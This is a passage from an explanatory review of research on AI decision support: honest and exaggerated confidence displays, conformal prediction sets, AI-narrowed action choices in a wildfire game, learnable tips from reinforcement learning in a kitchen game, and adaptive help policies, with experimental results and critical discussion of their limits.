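Each group had only about 25 people, so the differences between the last three rows mean little. But the marker fixed at 75% did nearly as well as the fitted exaggeration, even though it understated the advice's average accuracy on paintings, which was 90%. Most of the benefit may have come from hiding low confidence on individual paintings. If so, a designer could get that benefit honestly by telling people that the advice is right on 90% of paintings and leaving out the individual scores. The loan specialists received something similar, because "above 50%" amounts to a recommendation to approve with no confidence attached.

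Braghieri (2026) proves in *Paternalistic Information Design* that true but simplified messages can fully correct a person's bias only if they are both "safe" and "lossless". A safe message leads her to the best action despite her bias, and a lossless one leaves out nothing that the best decision depends on. In the invented lending example, "above 50%" is safe for an officer whose own estimate is 40%, but not for one whose estimate is 30%, who would still refuse the loan. Braghieri also finds that bias is hardest to correct in the decisions where information would be most valuable to someone who used it properly.

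Side information makes it harder to keep a message lossless. Suppose an officer learns in an interview that an applicant has just lost a job, and she correctly concludes that this lowers the chance of repayment by 20 points. With an exact score of 55% she should refuse, and with 90% she should approve. If she sees only "above 50%", she can't tell these cases apart. If the display instead exaggerated 55% to 77%, she would subtract 20 points, get 57% and approve a loan she should have refused.

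So designers can probably achieve the gain honestly when the machine has all the relevant information and people merely trust it too little. But letting the machine decide would then be more accurate than either method. When people have information the machine lacks, they need numbers they can combine with what they know, and the aligned confidence of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez is the most promising way to provide them. Designers have no good reason to display false confidence in either situation.

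A true message can still be chosen for its effect on the person, which some theories would count as manipulation. But she can check whether the message is true. If she records what happens to the loans that the machine scored above 50%, she will find that most were repaid.

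## Narrowing the options a person may choose from

Changing a confidence score leaves every option open, so a person who distrusts the machine can still ignore it. Stricter systems remove some of the options and require the decision-maker to choose from the rest, without recommending any one of them. A doctor might see three possible diagnoses instead of sixteen, with no indication of which is most likely.

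### Building a set that usually contains the right answer

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, designed such a system for classification, where each case has one true label, such as the animal in a photograph. It starts from an ordinary classifier that gives every label a probability. Always keeping the top three labels would be simple, but three is too many for an easy photograph and may be too few for a hard one. The system instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that varies the number of labels so that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works as follows:

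1. Take m past cases with known labels that the classifier did not train on.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off is the score at position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

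With 99 past cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the system keeps labels with a probability of at least 20%. If the classifier gives a photograph 55% for cat, 30% for dog, 10% for bear and 5% for bird, the person must choose between cat and dog. If it gives 97% for cat, "cat" is the only option.

The method works because a new case from the same source as the old ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, and 90 of those 100 positions are at or below the cut-off. This is true however bad the classifier is, although a bad classifier produces larger sets. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the sets could include the true label in nearly all the easy cases but omit it in many of the hard ones. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that even researchers sometimes misread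 the 90% as a guarantee about a particular set.

### Choosing how many options to leave

Short sets make the choice easier but omit the true label more often. If people must choose from the set, their accuracy is

P(the set contains the true label) × P(the person picks it when it is there)

These invented numbers show the trade-off:

| Sets that contain the true label | Person picks it when it is there | Final accuracy |
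|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing removed) | 76% | 76% |
| 98% | 88% | 86% |
| 95% | 94% | 89% |
| 85% | 98% | 83% |

Straitouri and colleagues therefore choose α to make people's final answers as accurate as possible, which amounts to minimising the decision loss by adjusting a single number. They had no data on people using the sets, so they predicted people's choices from the mistakes they make unaided. If C(k, y) is how often unaided people answer k when the truth is y, the predicted chance of picking the true label from a set is

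C(y, y) / Σ C(k, y), summed over the labels k in the set

Suppose people shown a blurry dog say "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 30% and "bear" 10%. Removing "bear" raises their predicted accuracy to 0.6/0.9, or 67%, but removing "cat" raises it to 0.6/0.7, or 86%. It therefore helps most to remove the wrong options that people choose most often.

In a simulation with photographs of ten kinds of object, unaided people were right 94.7% of the time and three classifiers were right between 92.8% and 96.4% of the time. Simulated people who chose from the narrowed sets of options were right about 99% of the time, but no real person used the system in this study.

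Conformal prediction always removes the labels with the lowest probabilities, which isn't always best for people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels whose true probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. People often confuse the first label with the other two but never confuse the second with the third. With all three options they are right 49% of the time, the best that conformal prediction can achieve here. The best set leaves out the first label, even though it is the most likely. People can always tell the other two apart, so they are right whenever the truth is one of those, which is 60% of the time.

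The researchers prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly for every large problem. Their method builds sets one label at a time, adding whichever label most improves the predicted accuracy, and keeps the best set it finds. By its own estimate of people's accuracy, it never does worse than conformal prediction. But in the three-label example, the better set guarantees a wrong answer in the 40% of cases where the first label is true.

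### Compulsory sets and sets that people can ignore

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether choosing from the set needs to be compulsory. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, who sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. One version of the system required participants to choose from the set, while the other encouraged them to do so but had an "Other" button that let them pick any label.

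People were more accurate with compulsory sets at every competitive setting of α. The researchers explain this with a count from the version with the "Other" button, where people rarely found the right answer when the set omitted it, and more often got the answer wrong when the set contained it. This count is weaker evidence than the accuracy result, because some of those wrong answers were in the set, and people can make that mistake with compulsory sets too.

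Prediction sets can still help when they are optional, meaning that people may choose a label outside the set. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with optional sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports that on easy images, optional sets were no better than showing the classifier's top answer. They had some advantage on images unlike those the classifier had trained on, especially when the sets were small.

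Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found a way to tune α on people's real choices without testing every setting separately. They assume that if someone picks the right label from a set of five, she would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it, and that if she fails with a small set that contains it, she would also have failed with a larger one. One answer therefore gives information about many settings. With m possible settings, t answers so far and at most T in total, the assumption reduces the limit on regret, the accuracy lost while searching, from about √(m · t · log T) to about √(t · log m · log T).

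The study supports a weaker form of the assumption, because people were more accurate on average with smaller sets that contained the true label, except on very easy photographs. Settings based on people's real choices also gave better results than settings based on the earlier formula for predicting choices. But the participants were not experts, and they saw the same photographs as the classifier, so the experiment did not test people who had information the classifier lacked.

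### The wildfire experiment

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks in which each decision affects the next. Participants played a game on a forest map of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn, every burning tile may set fire to its neighbours, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. The player puts out one burning tile per turn. Fires left alone burn out after three turns, and the final score is the number of tiles that never burned.

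The AI agent was a neural network trained by trial and error on 150,000 simulated games. For each burning tile, it estimated how well the game would go if the player put out that tile next. The system used these estimates to select which tiles the player could choose, and it faded out the others.

#### The rule for keeping an action

The system first rescales the estimates so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. It then keeps every action whose score is within ε of the best. Suppose four actions have scores of 1.00, 0.94, 0.85 and 0. Leaving aside some random noise described below, the rule gives:

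| ε | Lowest score allowed | Actions left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 |

At ε = 0 the player can only carry out the agent's choice, and at ε = 1 she plays without help. Since the range includes both extremes, a designer who finds the best ε will get results at least as good, on average, as the person or the agent would get alone. The best ε may be one of the extremes, such as 0 if the agent is much better than people at everything.

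#### Why the reward changes smoothly

Under this simple rule, the third action in the example is never available at ε = 0.149 and always available at ε = 0.150, so a tiny change in ε could cause a large change in results. To prevent this, the system adds a small random amount W to the score of every action except the best, which has the same effect as widening ε by W. It draws a new W each turn, and in the experiment W was usually less than 0.02. The third action's chance of being available now rises gradually, from about 5% at ε = 0.13 to 32% at 0.14, 62% at 0.145 and 100% at 0.15.

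A small change in ε therefore causes only a small change in how often each set of actions appears. If σ sets the size of the noise, the probabilities of the different sets change by a total of at most

(2√2 / (σ√π)) · |ε − ε′|

when ε changes to ε′. This limit doesn't depend on how many actions there are. Since people's choices depend on the sets they see, the researchers could also prove a limit on how fast the average reward changes with ε.

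#### Searching for the best value

Testing a value of ε requires people to play whole games. Smoothness makes this cheaper, because a result at one value also says something about nearby values. The researchers use a bandit algorithm, a type of method named after slot machines, which decides what to try next while it is still learning which option pays best. It goes as follows:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves.
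2. Have people play several games with ε at the midpoint of each interval, and average the results.
3. Discard any interval whose average is so far below the best that it is unlikely to contain the best ε.
4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint, until the budget of games runs out.

Step 3 requires a limit on how fast the reward can change with ε. If the reward changes by at most 150 points per unit of ε, no value in an interval 0.02 wide can give a reward more than 1.5 points above the midpoint's. The researchers used 150 in their search. The limit they had proved is above a million with the game's settings, which is too loose to rule anything out, so the proof doesn't guarantee that 150 was high enough.

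They ran the search afterwards on recorded games, so it did not guide the live experiment. It found the best ε on those recordings. With the same number of games, it also got closer to the best result than a search that spread the games evenly over 100 values of ε.

#### Results

The 1,600 participants each played 10 games. The researchers tested about 40 values of ε, assigning them to games at random. Results were best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best value, the average reward was 29.65% higher than for people playing alone and 2.31% higher than for the agent alone. The improvement over the agent is small but statistically significant, and it shows complementarity.

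The reward subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, so the 29.65% gain seems to mean that about 30% fewer tiles burned, rather than that 30% more were saved. Together with the 2.31% figure, it implies that the agent alone did about 28% better than people alone. Most of the gain came from preventing people from making moves that the agent rated badly, and the human contribution was the last 2.31%. The researchers also seem to have measured the gain on the same games they used to pick the best ε, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage, though several other values of ε also beat the agent.

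Players apparently had no information that the agent lacked, yet they must sometimes have chosen better than it did among the actions it rated almost equally.

The researchers acknowledge that this was one toy game and that the results might not carry over to real tasks. They also used the same ε in every situation, although a different value for each might work better. The method can't yet handle continuous actions, such as choosing a drug dose.

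### Whether ε measures human agency

Straitouri and colleagues say that ε controls "the level of human agency". This is accurate at the extremes, and raising ε never removes an option from a given situation. Between the extremes, though, ε measures how far below the agent's best estimate a person's choice may fall, which isn't the same as how much freedom she has.

At ε = 0.1, she can choose from three actions if the scores are 1.00, 0.98, 0.95 and 0, and from two if they are 1.00, 0.94, 0.85 and 0. If they are 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, only one action is left, so she makes no decision on that turn. A designer who reports only the value of ε therefore hasn't shown how often people had a choice.

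Another problem with the rescaling is that a terrible action nobody would pick can change which other actions she may choose from. Suppose the agent expects three actions to lose 10, 11 and 12 tiles, and a fourth to lose 110 on a larger map. The rescaled scores are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, so ε = 0.1 leaves the first three. Without the fourth action, the scores would be 1.00, 0.50 and 0, and the same ε would leave only the first.

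The rule also gives her a choice only when the agent's estimates are close. When the agent rates one action far above the rest, it removes the alternatives, so she can't correct its estimate even if it is badly wrong.

Other measures of agency can give a different answer. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations with AI systems into five levels, from tasks the AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. A wildfire player is continuously involved, since nothing happens until she clicks a tile, but on some turns only one tile is available. Measuring her involvement or how many choices she has also wouldn't show whether she understands why the other tiles are faded.

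The search for the best ε also preserves people's choice only as far as it raises the average reward. The classification system works the same way. When its classifier is accurate, many of its sets contain a single label, and in those cases the machine has in effect decided alone, although a person still enters the answer.

### When the removed option was the right one

In an invented example, a person is right on 76 of 100 cases alone and on 88 when she must choose from the set of options the system gives her. She may have gained 16 right answers and lost 4, because the sets left out the correct answer in 4 cases she would have got right alone. If the cases are patients, those 4 are worse off because of the system.

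Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use the term counterfactual harm for cases where someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. Overreliance on ordinary advice can also cause this harm, but people given such advice could still have chosen the right answer, which is impossible when the system has removed it from the options.

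This harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the system. The researchers again assume that removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The system then harms a person only when they would have answered correctly without it and the set omits the true label. A hospital could count such cases from doctors' unaided answers before any doctor used the system.

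The assumption can't be tested directly. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, that smaller sets containing the true label don't lower people's accuracy on average, but it gives only a range for the rate of harm. The low end is the count just described. The high end adds every case where the person was wrong alone and the set contains the true label. If the low end is 4% of cases and the added cases are another 20%, the rate of harm is between 4% and 24%. The researchers found that the range is often this wide or similarly unhelpful.

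Under the stronger assumption, the designer can set a limit on the average harm. With n past cases, k of which would have been harmful, the system may use a setting only if

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

For example, with 199 past cases and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 9. The designer can then pick the most accurate of the permitted settings.

Straitouri and colleagues tested this on the distorted photographs, using both simulated choices and the real ones from the earlier experiment. The method usually kept harm within the limit. But every setting that could remove options caused some harm, and a 1% limit ruled out the most accurate settings. Designers must therefore decide how many right answers to take away in exchange for higher average accuracy. The limit applies only to average harm, so the harm could be concentrated in one group of patients. It also treats every mistake as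 equally bad.

The harm could be worse when the person has information the system lacks. Suppose a patient tells the doctor about a recent trip to a region with malaria, but the records don't mention it. The system might offer only flu, COVID-19 and a throat infection, and the doctor could not enter malaria even though she has good reason to suspect it. The photograph experiments didn't test this situation. Hullman and colleagues argue that we should expect probabilities based only on the model's data to be wrong from the point of view of a person who has information the model lacks.

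#### Letting the person propose first

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) reverse the order. The person first lists the answers she considers possible, and the machine then removes some and adds others. The machine may only rarely remove the true answer from her list, and it must usually add the true answer if she left it out.

They prove that the smallest sets meeting both limits use two probability thresholds, one for answers the person proposed and one for all others. Suppose a doctor proposes flu and malaria, and the machine keeps her answers if their probability is at least 2% but adds new ones only at 15% or more. The machine gives flu 60%, COVID-19 25%, a throat infection 12% and malaria 3%. The final set is flu, COVID-19 and malaria. Malaria stays because the doctor proposed it, even though the machine rates it least likely.

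In tests on images, numerical predictions and medical text, the combined sets contained the right answer more often than the person's or the machine's own sets, or were smaller, or both. A version that keeps adjusting the thresholds can handle people who change their proposals as they get used to the machine. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends the method to several rounds of exchange and lets the user define what counts as harm. Combining sets is a better design for people with side information. But Noorani and colleagues measured the quality of the sets, not what people finally chose from them, so it isn't known whether decisions improve as much as they do with compulsory sets.

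### Not having to learn when to trust the machine

The main argument for compulsory sets is that people don't have to judge whether the machine is wrong in a particular case, which they often do badly. They only have to pick the best of the remaining options. The designer has already used data on how people perform to decide how far to rely on the machine.

The photograph experiment supports this, since people did worse when they could choose answers outside the set. But the designer's choice depends on the quality of the data behind it. Hullman and colleagues warn against generalizing from the setting that worked best in one experiment, because people use sets in different ways. Some form their own answer first and check whether it is in the set, while others read the set first and consider only the answers in it. A setting tuned on one group could be wrong for another group, or for the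 same people a year later.

Experts also need a way to override the machine when it fails badly. In their first paper, Straitouri and colleagues compare their system to aircraft controls that restrict what a pilot can do, and add that an expert should still be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. But the expert must then judge when the machine is wrong, which compulsory sets were meant to avoid. The "Other" button was this kind of switch, and people did worse with it. People might use a switch only when they have strong evidence if it took more effort, such as writing a reason, but these experiments didn't test that.

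## Tips and adaptive help that aim to teach

Retrained classifiers, adjusted confidence scores and narrowed options are meant to improve the decision at hand, not the person's skill at the task, so she may later decide no better than before without the machine's help.

Two groups of researchers have tried to improve people's skill as well. One built an algorithm that finds a short rule people can learn and apply themselves. The other built a system that chooses, question by question, what kind of help to give. Both used reinforcement learning, in which software uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing which action to take in each situation.

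### Finding the most useful tip

Some good strategies are easy to state but hard to discover. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) gives the example of experienced doctors who have learned to order laboratory tests as early as possible so that patients wait less. A new doctor may take a long time to notice this because many other decisions and events also affect the wait, and in a rural hospital she may have no colleagues to ask.

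The algorithm searches records of people's past decisions for tips of the form "in situations of this kind, take this action". The best tip is the one that would most improve results if people followed it and otherwise decided as before.

The records can't show this directly, because they contain only decisions that people made without the tip. Testing every possible tip on new people would be too expensive. The algorithm therefore estimates each tip's value as follows:

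1. Record how people play, including every situation s they faced and every action a they took.
2. Train a neural network to do the task well by trial and error.
3. Use the trained network to estimate Q\*(s, a), the total reward still to come if someone takes action a in situation s and plays perfectly afterwards.
4. For each candidate tip, go through the recorded decisions and replace the person's action with the tip's action wherever the tip applies.
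5. Add up the Q\* values for each game, average over all games, and pick the tip with the highest result.

With k recorded games of T decisions each, the score of a tip ρ is

(1/k) Σᵢ Σₜ Q\*(sᵢₜ, a′ᵢₜ)

where a′ is the tip's action if the tip applies and the person's own action if it doesn't.

Suppose a player must finish a set of orders quickly and loses one point for each time step. The player tells the chef to put a burger on a plate, after which perfect play would need 14 more steps. If the chef had waited instead, perfect play would have needed only 11. The tip "chef should never plate" therefore gains 3 points for that decision. If the same mistake occurs once in half of the recorded games, the tip's score is 1.5 points per game better than no tip.

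Tips score higher when they correct mistakes that do more harm to the result. A simpler algorithm might pick the actions a perfect player takes most often, but some of those actions barely affect the result.

The estimate generously assumes that everyone follows the tip and that people face roughly the same situations with the tip as without it, although following a tip changes what happens next. Bastani and colleagues didn't use a model of human behavior because they thought it was too hard to predict, before anyone had seen a tip, how many people would adopt it.

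They also removed tips that applied in fewer than 10% of recorded situations and tips that contradicted the trained network more than half the time. They then merged related rules, so that instructions for the chef to cook burger 1 and burger 2 became "chef should cook twice". In early trials, people could not combine several tips, even when the combination was part of the best strategy.

### The virtual kitchen

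To test the tips, Bastani and colleagues built a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to complete four burger orders in as few time steps as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, cook it, and then plate it. The chef takes 4 steps to cook and 6 to plate, the sous-chef takes 8 and 2, and the server takes 12 and 1. Players learn these times only by assigning the tasks.

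The game is difficult because assigning a task to an idle worker can be a mistake. If the only available task is cooking, the player can give it to the server, who cooks slowly, or keep the server free for the next plating job.

In the standard version of the game, people played three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted version, they played two rounds with all three and then four without the chef. The best possible results are 20 steps with the chef and 34 without.

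The researchers first recorded 183 people playing the standard version and 172 playing the disrupted one, all without tips. They ran the main experiment with new players, 1,317 in the standard version and 1,011 in the disrupted one, and randomly assigned each player to one of four groups. One group saw no tip, and another saw the algorithm's tip. A third saw the tip that the earlier players had most often chosen from a list of 13 or 14 as the most useful for newcomers. The last group saw a tip from the simpler algorithm, which favoured actions that a perfect player takes often. In the disrupted version, the groups differed in this way only after the chef had left.

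The table shows the average number of steps in the final round, from the *Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

| Source of the tip | Tip with full kitchen | Steps | Tip without the chef | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | | 23.86 | | 37.82 |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | 22.99 | Server should cook twice | 37.14 |
| Earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | 24.06 | Server should cook once | 37.62 |
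| Simpler algorithm | Chef should chop once | 24.04 | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 |

The algorithm's tip did significantly better than every alternative in both versions. (The main paper reports its result with the full kitchen as 22.5 steps rather than 22.99.) Compared with no tip, it saved a small number of steps on average, 0.87 in the standard version and 0.68 in the disrupted one. But the fewest possible steps are 20 and 34, respectively, so the tip removed about 23% of the avoidable delay in the standard version and 18% in the disrupted one.

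The algorithm had predicted larger savings, 2.43 steps for the first tip and 2.32 for the second. An overestimate would be expected because its score assumes everyone follows the tip and then plays perfectly.

The tip made a bigger difference to how many people found a perfect solution. With the full kitchen, 35% of those who saw the tip found one in the final round, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, 19% found one, compared with less than 1% in every other group.

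The disrupted version also shows why experienced players may not be the best teachers. The fastest schedule without the chef has the server cook two burgers, even though the server cooks very slowly. Earlier players could choose that advice from a list, but the most popular choice was "server should cook once", with 28% of the votes, followed by "server should never cook", with 24%. The best players had the same favourite as everyone else. However, choosing one line from a list is a limited form of human advice, and a colleague who could watch someone play and answer questions might have taught them more.

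One weakness of the experiment is that its results include only 1,011 of the 1,965 people who started the disrupted version. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check, ignored the instructions or took too long to finish. If a tip affected who finished in time, the comparison between groups could be slightly biased. The researchers had announced these exclusions in advance and ran all the groups at the same time, which makes serious bias less likely.

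### Why people ignored good advice at first

People were slow to accept the algorithm's tip in the disrupted version. They had just spent two rounds learning never to let the server cook, and the new tip was to let the server cook twice. More people followed the earlier players' tip, which was to have the server cook once, because it was closer to what they already believed. People who saw no tip had the server cook once about as often as people who got that tip, so it mostly matched what players would have done anyway.

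The share of people following the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Comments after the game suggest that people tested it first. One player thought the tip looked wrong and ignored it, then had trouble, "so I tried it and came out ahead." Another tried it in two rounds, did badly both times and gave up on it.

Distrust of machines doesn't seem to explain the slow start, because the players didn't know where the tips came from. In a small trial with 90 people, telling half of them that an AI algorithm had produced the tip made no clear difference to how many followed it.

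If reluctance was the only problem, persuading more people to follow the tip should have improved their results. Bastani and colleagues tested this on another 1,496 people in the disrupted version. They paid some people the maximum bonus for following the tip in the first two rounds without the chef. They told a second group that most of the best players had followed it, and gave a third group both the payment and the message. A fourth group saw "server should cook once" for one round, then "server should cook twice".

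In the final round, after the extra payments had stopped, the share of people following the tip was 18 percentage points higher in the paid group than in the tip-only group. It was 8 points higher with the message and 13 points higher with both. Introducing the tip in two stages made no meaningful difference.

Payment alone saved 0.4 steps, but the message made no measurable difference to speed, with or without payment. Bastani and colleagues conclude that getting people to follow a tip doesn't guarantee better results, because they also have to work out how to fit it into the rest of their play. The group that got both payment and the message supports this, since many more people followed the tip but they were no faster. The payment-only result is less clear. The researchers call 0.4 steps a small gain, but the tip saved only 0.68 steps in the main experiment.

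### Learning more than the tip says

A tip covers only part of a good strategy. Bastani and colleagues checked how often people followed rules that nobody had shown them, to see whether they had worked out the rest of the strategy.

Without the chef, a perfect schedule also has the sous-chef plate two burgers and the server chop the meat for only one. People who saw "server should cook twice" increasingly did both. The other groups didn't, except that people told to have the sous-chef plate twice did so. Their rule was correct, but it didn't lead them to the rest of the strategy, and they finished more slowly than people with no tip. The rule concerned a step late in the game, while the main source of delay was cooking.

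Some of this extra learning may follow directly from the tip, since a server who is busy cooking two burgers has less time to chop. But finishing in 34 steps also requires getting the rest of the schedule right, and almost everyone who did so had seen the algorithm's tip. This is good evidence that the tip helped people discover things it didn't mention.

What the players learned may have been specific to this kitchen. The tip stayed on the screen in every round it applied to, and the kitchen stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test whether players could manage a different kitchen. Their answers to another question suggest they might have struggled. After the standard version, the researchers asked players to imagine that the chef had left and to choose the best tip for that situation. The most popular answer was that the server shouldn't cook, which is right only when there is a chef.

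### Choosing the kind of help for each question

A tip is the same for everybody. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) instead trained policies that adapt the help to the person and the question. They could train a policy to improve the person's current answer, later answers without help, or both.

The task was to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is 31, inactive and obese, and he wants to lose weight and become more flexible. One set is Pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other is running, dancing and skipping. The first is better because it suits his wish for flexibility. An expert in exercise science had decided the correct answers, each of which depended on one of four concepts: the person's goal, the right intensity, safety or a medical condition.

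For each question, the policy chose one of four kinds of help:

- no help at all
- an explanation only, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- a recommendation together with the explanation
- a button that showed the recommendation and explanation if the person clicked on it

The researchers scripted the AI's recommendations, which let them control how often the AI was wrong. A wrong recommendation came with a true but unhelpful explanation. For Daniel, the AI might recommend the second set and explain that running makes him work as hard as he can.

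#### What the policy knew

The policy made its choice from five facts, which together describe the current state:

- whether the person was high or low in need for cognition, meaning how much she enjoys thinking hard, based on four survey questions
- which of the four concepts the question was about
- whether the AI's recommendation was right or wrong
- whether she had been right at least 60% of the time so far on that concept
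- whether she had done well or badly on three questions at the start

With four concepts and two possible values for each of the other facts, there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

#### Weighing accuracy now against skill later

After each question, the reward for the chosen kind of help was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if she answered the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d is 1 if she later answered a test question on the same concept correctly without help, and 0 if not. The number λ sets how much her later performance matters. Suppose a recommendation leads her to the right answer now but she gets the later question wrong. The reward is 1 when λ = 0, 0 when λ = 1 and 0.5 when λ = 0.5.

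The researchers used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how valuable each kind of help a is in each state s. It updates the estimate after every recorded answer:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state at the next question, and the maximum is over the kinds of help a′ available there. α sets how far each answer moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The finished policy chooses the kind of help with the highest Q in each state.

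For the accuracy policy, the researchers set λ = 0 and γ = 0, so only the current answer counted. If the estimate is 0.50 and α is 0.1, a right answer raises it to 0.50 + 0.1(1 − 0.50) = 0.55, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.45. After many updates, this policy is in effect a table showing which kind of help most often led to a right answer in each state. For the learning policy, they set λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, so only unaided answers counted and rewards from later questions got almost full weight.

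#### The data from 142 people

The researchers trained these policies offline, on stored data. This avoided trying out poor kinds of help on live users and let the researchers inspect a policy before anyone used it.

The data came from 142 people, who each answered 33 questions. Nine were test questions without help, spread over the beginning, middle and end. For the other 24, the researchers picked the kind of help largely at random, and the AI was right on 75% of them. This produced 3,408 answers to learn from, or about 13 for each combination of state and kind of help.

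The trained accuracy policies were simple: they mostly showed the recommendation and explanation, or the explanation alone, when the AI was right, and usually gave no help when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, they sometimes offered the button instead. This was nearly the same as giving no help, because in the stored data these people had clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in need for cognition.

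The learning policy for people low in need for cognition favoured explanations without a recommendation. An earlier study found that people learn from such explanations, perhaps because they have to work out the answer themselves.

### Accuracy improved, but learning mostly didn't

The first test had 316 participants. They answered 6 questions alone, then 21 with help from an AI that was right 71.4% of the time, then 6 more alone. The table shows how many they got right with help and on the final 6, where the scores are adjusted for how well they did on the first 6.

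| Kind of help | High need for cognition: with help | Later, alone | Low need for cognition: with help | Later, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 61% | 70% | 56% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 61% | 68% | 66% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 67% | 63% | 65% | 64% |

In both groups, people were significantly more accurate with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. Those high in need for cognition achieved complementarity, since their 75% accuracy exceeded both the 59% for people alone and the 71.4% for the AI.

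The learning policy had one significant advantage over the accuracy policy, which was among people low in need for cognition. Those who had used the learning policy scored 66% on the later questions, 10 points more than those who had used the accuracy policy. But people who had always seen a recommendation and explanation scored 64%, which was not significantly different from the learning policy's 66%. The 10-point gap therefore seems to come mainly from how little people learned with the accuracy policy, and there is no sign that the learning policy taught them more than always showing a recommendation and explanation did.

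The second test had 964 participants and three more kinds of help. One was a policy trained with λ = 0.5 to improve both accuracy and learning. Another picked the help at random, and the last always gave an explanation without a recommendation. The AI was right on 11 (73.3%) of the 15 questions with help.

| Kind of help | High need for cognition: with help | Later, alone | Low need for cognition: with help | Later, alone |
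|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 63% | 77% | 62% |
| Policy for both | 72% | 64% | 73% | 62% |
| Learning policy | 67% | 60% | 68% | 62% |
| Random help | 68% | 65% | 68% | 62% |
| Always an explanation only | 69% | 62% | 70% | 66% |
| Always a recommendation and explanation | 69% | 63% | 67% | 58% |

The accuracy policy again significantly beat random help and both fixed kinds of help. This time people low in need for cognition achieved complementarity, scoring 77% compared with the AI's 73.3%. But the learning policy's advantage disappeared. This group scored 62% on the later questions whether they had used the accuracy policy, the learning policy or random help.

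The policy for both goals was not significantly worse than the accuracy policy at improving accuracy or than the learning policy at improving learning. This does not show that it solves the trade-off, because the second test found no trade-off. In the first test, people low in need for cognition were 2 points less accurate with the learning policy but later scored 10 points higher alone. In the second, they were 9 points less accurate and later scored no higher alone.

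People were also poor judges of what they had learned. In the second test, those high in need for cognition felt they had learned more with the accuracy policy and the policy for both goals than with several of the others, but their later scores didn't differ significantly.

#### An unrealistic advantage

The accuracy results depend on the policy being given information, in both training and the tests, about whether the AI's recommendation was right. A real system would not have this information. If it did, it could recommend the other set of exercises whenever its first choice was wrong, and be right every time. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as adapting to how confident the AI is, but these experiments used the true answer in place of confidence.

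Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say that it made the results easier to interpret. The experiments show that people decide better when misleading help is removed. A real system would have to use its confidence to decide when to withhold help, so the benefit would depend on how well that confidence separates right recommendations from wrong ones. The complementarity in these tests is therefore weak evidence of what a working system would achieve.

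#### Why learning was harder

Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on learning. First, a policy can only choose among the kinds of help it has, and they knew of only one kind, an explanation without a recommendation, that earlier research had found to teach people anything. Second, they accidentally weakened the second test when they added unaided questions to measure learning better, which left only 5 questions with help for each concept, down from 7.

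Some evidence supports the first reason. In the second test, people low in need for cognition who always saw only explanations later scored 66% when working alone, compared with 58% for those who always saw recommendations too. This difference was significant when the researchers compared just those two groups, but not when they compared all six and corrected for the number of comparisons. In a later study, the same team found that people learned significantly more from explanations that addressed a likely misunderstanding than from ordinary ones. Better teaching methods therefore seem possible, and a policy that could choose them might do better.

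But a shortage of methods can't be the whole reason. The learning policy adapted the help to the person and question, and it often chose explanations without a recommendation, yet it did no better than always showing such explanations.

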